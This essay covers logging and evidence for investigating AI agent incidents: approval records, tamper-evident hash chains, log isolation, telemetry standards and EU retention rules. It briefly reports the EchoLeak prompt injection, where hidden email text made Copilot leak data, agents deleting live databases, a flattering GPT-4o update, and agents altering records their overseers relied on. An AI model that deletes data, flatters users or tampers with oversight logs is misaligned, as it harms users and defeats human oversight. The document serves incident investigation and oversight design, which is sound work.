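Even an accident board with full legal powers could obtain only the records that exist. The organisation that runs an AI agent decides most of what will be recorded when it sets the agent up. Nobody can reconstruct months later what was on a reviewer's screen or which permissions were in force if they weren't recorded at the time.

### Causes inside the agent

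*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and include the agent's training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the model, its tools and the user). Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its instructions and information, such as failing to notice something, to understand it, to choose a sensible course of action or to carry it out. The term "cognitive" describes observable faults and doesn't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

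Different kinds of faults can look the same from outside. In one of their examples, a support agent normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order system's rate limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who reads only the conversation would conclude that the agent neglected to check, but a log that includes the tool's error message would show that it tried and the lookup failed.

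The public record of an incident can leave its cause unclear. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft, hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories show that a malicious email was the trigger and that no filter stopped it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the advisories whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Because these faults need different repairs, an investigator would have to tell them apart, which would require at least the exact text that the model received and its written reasoning.

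The framework draws on human-factors methods, which study how people err at work, but it attributes cognitive errors only to the agent. The records it lists include what the user typed and what the agent sent back, but no entry for a person who approves an action. Its four kinds of cognitive error apply just as well to that person. A clerk who approved the deletion of a client's folder may have missed a warning, misread it, understood it and accepted the risk, or meant to refuse and clicked the wrong button. A log entry that reads "approved" doesn't show which of these happened.

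### What to record about the run

The table extends the framework to the people around the agent and pairs each question about an incident with the record investigators could use to answer it.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Had anything about the agent changed? | the exact versions of the model, its instructions and its scaffolding, with a dated list of changes |
| What did the model have to go on? | the text it received at each step, after any cutting or summarising |
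| Did a tool fail or mislead the agent? | every request to a tool and its full result, including errors |
| Why was the agent able to do it? | the permissions in force, the credentials it used and who granted them |
| Would it do the same again? | a snapshot of the environment, the random state and the model's settings |
| What did the reviewer know? | the approval record |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | who had the power to stop the run, what alerts they received and how long a stop takes |

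The list of changes should include small ones that passed their own tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might together have caused the problem. An investigator who had a list of only the major changes could not have considered that explanation.

The text the model received can differ from the stored conversation. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so in a long run the scaffolding drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. Suppose a user writes "never touch the live database" in the third message, and the summary made at step 90 omits it. If the agent deletes the database at step 100, it appears to have disobeyed, because the instruction is still in the stored conversation. But the model had not received the instruction for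 ten steps, so the fault is in the scaffolding. In the Replit case, a record of the text the model received would show whether it still included the freeze on changes when the model deleted the data.

Keeping this text sounds expensive because each step repeats most of the one before. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and a run has 200 steps, saving the whole text each time takes

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) \approx 20 \text{ million tokens},$$

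or about 80 megabytes. But the run contains only 200,000 different tokens, which take up less than one megabyte. The logging software can store each message once and, for each step, list which messages it sent and in what order.

Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. They also recommend recording how the agent got access, since it may have used the user's credentials or the developer's, or opened its own account. An investigator also needs a record of the agent's permissions at the time of the incident, because somebody will usually narrow them within hours, and the settings will then no longer show that the agent could have done what it did.

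A snapshot of the environment must include the position in the random number sequence. The organisation should also obtain a replay certificate before an incident. Snapshots of a large database take up a lot of storage, so it makes sense to take them just before irreversible actions.

The last row of the table covers who could have stopped a run and how quickly. A manager with a stop button makes no difference in an event like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. If the log lists only the names, an investigator may blame someone who had no time to intervene.

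### The approval record

An approval record logs what a person was shown, how long they were shown it, what options they had and which they chose. To help investigators distinguish between possible explanations for a bad approval, the record needs more fields than this definition suggests.

| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, role and authority | whether this person could really refuse |
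| The display, exactly as it appeared | what the reviewer could have known |
| The action requested, in full | whether the agent then did what the reviewer had approved |
| Time the display appeared and time of the reply | whether there was time to read it |
| Details the reviewer opened or scrolled to | whether the reviewer looked beyond the summary |
| Available replies, and what the software does after each | whether the reply was advice or a decision |
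| The reply and any comment | what the reviewer chose, and sometimes why |
| Number of earlier requests in the session | whether habit or fatigue may have played a part |

The log needs separate fields for the request shown to the reviewer and the command the agent runs, because the two can differ. An agent may ask to "tidy up temporary files" when its command deletes a whole directory. The reviewer looks reckless if the log holds only the command, and the agent's request looks harmless if it holds only the summary.

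Review times can show that a reviewer did not read a request, but not that the reviewer did. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 400-word request takes 96 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approved it after three seconds did not read it. A reviewer who approved it after ten minutes may have studied it closely or been doing something else. The deployment should measure review time from when the request appears on the reviewer's screen. If the agent sends a request at 13:20 and the approval comes at 14:02, the reviewer may have had it open for only two seconds.

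In the Austin case, the field for available replies would have shown whether the remote worker could answer "not sure". The field should also include what happens if nobody replies. Some software waits, but other software could continue after a time limit, and the log may then contain an "approval" that no person gave.

Organisations often keep much weaker records of human oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. In its view, evidence of oversight consists of a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the route for escalating a problem and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These items describe how oversight is arranged in general, and the approval record adds what happened on a particular occasion.

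### One deletion and four explanations

Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent to speed up a slow sales report. The agent proposes deleting a database table called "orders_old", an engineer approves, and the shop loses its only record of 8,000 customer returns. The agent's proposal may have been wrong, the summary on the engineer's screen may have been misleading, the engineer may have approved carelessly, or the agent may have had more permission than it needed. More than one of these may be true.

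A basic log contains the agent's command, the word "approved" with the engineer's name, and the database's reply that the table is gone. A full log contains the records in the two tables above.

| Explanation | Basic log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal | the agent asked to delete the table | a query two steps earlier had returned rows added that morning |
| Misleading summary | no evidence | the screen described the table as "unused since 2024" |
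| Careless approval | no evidence | the request was on screen for 50 seconds, and the engineer opened the full command |
| Excessive permission | the command worked, so the agent had permission | the agent's account could delete any table, but the task required only adding an index |

The basic log shows that the agent proposed the deletion and was able to carry it out. The log would be the same whether the summary was misleading or the engineer was careless, so an investigator could not use it to tell which was the case. With only this log, the investigator would probably blame the engineer, whose name is in it.

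The full log suggests that the error came from the summary. It also shows that the agent had evidence against its proposal, which makes the error worse than one based on out-of-date documentation. The engineer spent 50 seconds on the request and opened the command, but the command did not show when anyone had last used the table. No log contains the standard for the job, which is needed to judge whether a competent engineer should also have queried the database.

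The log also affects which repairs look worthwhile. Let $P$, $S$, $C$ and $E$ equal 1 if the proposal was wrong, the summary misleading, the approval careless and the permission excessive. If an engineer who reads an accurate summary always refuses, the loss is

$$Y = \min\bigl(P,\ E,\ \max(S, C)\bigr).$$

In the version above, $S = 1$ and $C = 0$, so an accurate summary would have saved the data. Suppose instead that the screen carried a clear warning and the engineer approved after two seconds. Then $S = 0$ and $C = 1$, and more care from the engineer would have saved the data. In a third version, the summary was false and the engineer approved it after two seconds without reading it. Neither fault then passes the but-for test, as in the leak case, because an accurate summary would have gone unread and a careful engineer would have read a false one. The proposal and the permission pass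 the but-for test in all three versions, so narrowing the agent's permissions is the safest repair if the investigator can't tell which version occurred.

The "always refuses" in the formula is an assumption. Because the full log preserves the exact screen, the shop can test that assumption by showing other engineers a corrected version of the screen.

### Detecting later edits with a hash chain

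An engineer who fears blame, or a company that fears a lawsuit, may want to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a text with one letter changed gives a different one, and with a good function nobody can in practice find another text with the same code. In a chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry's text $m_i$ and on the code before it:

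$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i).$$

With invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer), the deletion might produce this log:

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to delete orders_old | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Engineer approves | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Database deletes orders_old | b904 | 2fd8 |

If someone later changes entry 2 to "Engineer refuses", the entry's code changes to, say, 51a3. Entry 3 still contains b904 as the previous code, so anyone who recomputes the codes will find the mismatch.

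A forger who controls the whole log can also recompute the codes for entries 2 and 3, making the chain consistent again. The final code will no longer be 2fd8, but only someone who kept a copy of 2fd8 can notice. The organisation should therefore regularly send the latest code to someone the forger can't influence, such as an outside company. If it does this every hour, a forger can rewrite undetected only the entries added since the last copy was sent. An outside copy also exposes a forger who removes entry 3, which the log alone would not reveal because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain.

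None of this helps if an entry was false when the software wrote it. Suppose the engineer clicked "refuse" and a bug in the approval page recorded "approves". The chain would correctly show that nobody had changed entry 2, and a reader might trust the entry more as a result. In the Horizon cases, a hash chain would have shown only that nobody had changed the false shortfalls after the software computed them. A chain also can't reveal an event that never produced an entry. To find either kind of fault, an investigator has to compare the log with a record from another system, such as the database's list of the commands it executed and the accounts that sent them.

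### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can delete a table may also be able to delete a log. An agent told to free up disk space may reasonably choose to delete old logs first, with no intent to hide anything. An agent may also intend to hide something, and the METR team at OpenAI found that agents had altered some of the records the team relied on.

The log is safest when a separate program writes it as requests pass between the agent and its tools, using an account whose credentials the agent never has. That program should be able to add entries but not change or remove them. The log should also be kept on different storage from the agent's work. At PocketOS, a log stored beside the backups would have been lost too.

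This arrangement also makes the record independent of the agent's own account. A program at the boundary records the command the agent sent, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. A log written by the agent is only its description of its own actions, so it has the same weakness as the Replit agent's confession.

A separate log can fail while the agent keeps running, for example when its storage fills up. The organisation must decide in advance whether the agent should then stop or continue without a record. Stopping is inconvenient for an agent that answers routine questions, but it is a sensible rule for any irreversible action.

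### What tools and standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call to a model that generates a reply or requests a tool, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the scheme to agents. An incident often crosses several companies' systems, and without a shared format, investigators have to translate each log before they can compare them.

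The agent's side of the format has grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the additions from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.38 added tool definitions and the details of tool calls, and version 1.39 covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. None of the listed additions records a person's approval. An organisation can add its own fields for that, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

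The format is also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, marked them as in development, and had made no official release from there by 21 August. Version 1.37 had already renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. An investigator who searches a year of logs by the new name will miss entries that use the old one, so each entry should record its format version.

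An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is nearly ready. The November 2025 draft, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk. Organisations must also document any interaction with human controllers, justify the accuracy of their timestamps, and specify what the system does if the log's memory overflows. The draft says that logging "can include" checks for tampering with the log.

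The draft covers human actions more fully than OpenTelemetry's additions do. It gives "user override event" as an example of a log entry type and mentions decisions that involve a person, such as approving a transaction. It also defines a transfer of control, the moment when one controller replaces another, which a lane-keeping car's data store captures. But a log of overrides would contain nothing about a reviewer who approved every request, who is often the one an investigator most needs to understand. A full approval record would fit the draft, which even allows screenshots as entries, but its general clauses leave each organisation to decide whether the risk justifies keeping such a record.

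*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international text reached its last drafting stage in June 2026. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. The German standards body DIN now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

AI companies also keep logs on their own servers. A user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which staff can use to find the activity log and its metadata. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't analyse reports that stay inside a company, and that the company has little incentive to share some of its findings. An organisation that depends on its supplier's log may therefore have to request evidence from a party that shares responsibility for the incident. It can avoid this by keeping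 its own record of the same exchanges.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act sets three logging duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products. Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events are the ones relevant to spotting risks, to monitoring after sale by the provider (usually the company that developed the system) and to monitoring in use by the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both periods are subject to other laws, including those on personal data.

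The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed these duties and the other high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

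Only one rule in Article 12 covers reviewers. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must identify the people who verified the results, but the article does not require a record of what they saw or how long they looked. Probably none of these duties would apply to the shop's database agent, because speeding up a sales report is not a high-risk use.

Six months may also be too short. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident in August, about seven months later, so a company that deleted its logs at the legal minimum might have had nothing left to examine. The right period depends on how long incidents take to come to light. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and discovery takes $\tau$ days on average, then the share of incidents that someone discovers within $T$ days, while the logs still exist, is

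$$1 - e^{-T/\tau}.$$

If incidents are discovered after an average of 90 days, logs kept for 30 days would still exist for 28% of them, and logs kept for 180 days for 86%. The 90-day average is invented, and an organisation could replace it with one from its own past incidents. That average would be too low, however, because it would leave out incidents that nobody has found yet.

### What the records cost

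Of the burdens of logging, storage is the easiest to estimate. The text of a 200-step run takes up a few megabytes at most if the software avoids storing the same text repeatedly. Copying a 50-gigabyte database in full before every step would take up 10 terabytes, so a deployment needs a rule for when to take snapshots. According to the ISO draft, logging also makes a system more complex and can reduce its performance.

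Privacy is a harder problem because the most useful records are also the most revealing. The exact text a model received may include a customer's medical letter or an employee's complaint. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping the complete ones for investigators who ask. AI companies already limit what they keep. In 2025, Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. These customers can still log what they send and receive, but they then have to protect those logs themselves.

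The approval record logs how long each engineer spends on each screen, so it also shows how fast each engineer works. Being watched this way is unpleasant. If managers also use the record to rank staff, engineers who know that three-second approvals look bad will leave requests open for a minute before clicking, and the times will no longer show who read what. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving access only to investigators, and only after an incident. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. Employers should also tell workers before introducing approval records, even if the law doesn't require it.

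Lawyers may reasonably object that a detailed log helps the other side in a lawsuit. A log showing that an agent had more power over a live database than it needed would be awkward in court. According to Ezell and colleagues, uncertainty about liability discourages organisations from documenting incidents. But missing records can also hurt a company, and they may have hurt Tesla with the jury in the Benavides case. Without an approval record, a company can't show that its reviewer had a clear warning and enough time.

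### Tiers and rehearsals

Keeping different records for different periods reduces most of these costs. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period for complete logs, with an extension when an investigation needs one and longer periods in settings where incidents are likelier or more serious. One possible scheme looks like this:

| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Versions, permissions, approval records without their screens, hash codes | two years |
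| Text the model received, tool results, reviewers' screens | six months, or two years if the agent can do something irreversible |
| Environment snapshots | 30 days |
| Anything connected with a suspected incident | until the inquiry and any legal case have ended |

The periods are only illustrative, but any scheme should base the tier on what the agent is able to do rather than on its task. The PocketOS agent's task was routine, so a scheme based on tasks would have put its run in the lowest tier. Any scheme must also stop deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. This has to happen automatically across every system that holds part of the record, or a scheduled clean-up may remove the snapshot while people are still deciding whether anything went wrong.

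A tiered scheme can still leave out something essential. The ISO draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Rehearsals can reveal such gaps before an incident. Someone picks an ordinary run from a few months ago and asks a colleague who wasn't involved to establish what the model received, what the reviewer saw and which permissions applied. In a more demanding version, the organisers plant a known error in a test run so that they can check the colleague's answer, as in the staged exoskeleton accident. IAPP finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that those policies cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs, which suggests one reason rehearsals would often fail at first.

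These recommendations rest more on argument than on evidence. Ezell and colleagues reason from aviation, healthcare and other industries where detailed incident reports are normal, and they apply their framework to one case, EchoLeak, using public information. They do not test whether investigators with the recommended records reach better conclusions. The case for rehearsals is also an argument by analogy, and reviewers may behave differently when they know someone is timing them.

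A trial would be fairly simple to run. The organisers would plant errors in the proposal, summary or permissions of a few hundred agent runs, and have paid reviewers approve or refuse the requests. They would then give one group of investigators the basic logs and another the full logs, and count how often each group named the right cause. If the group with the full logs did only slightly better, organisations would have good reason to keep less.
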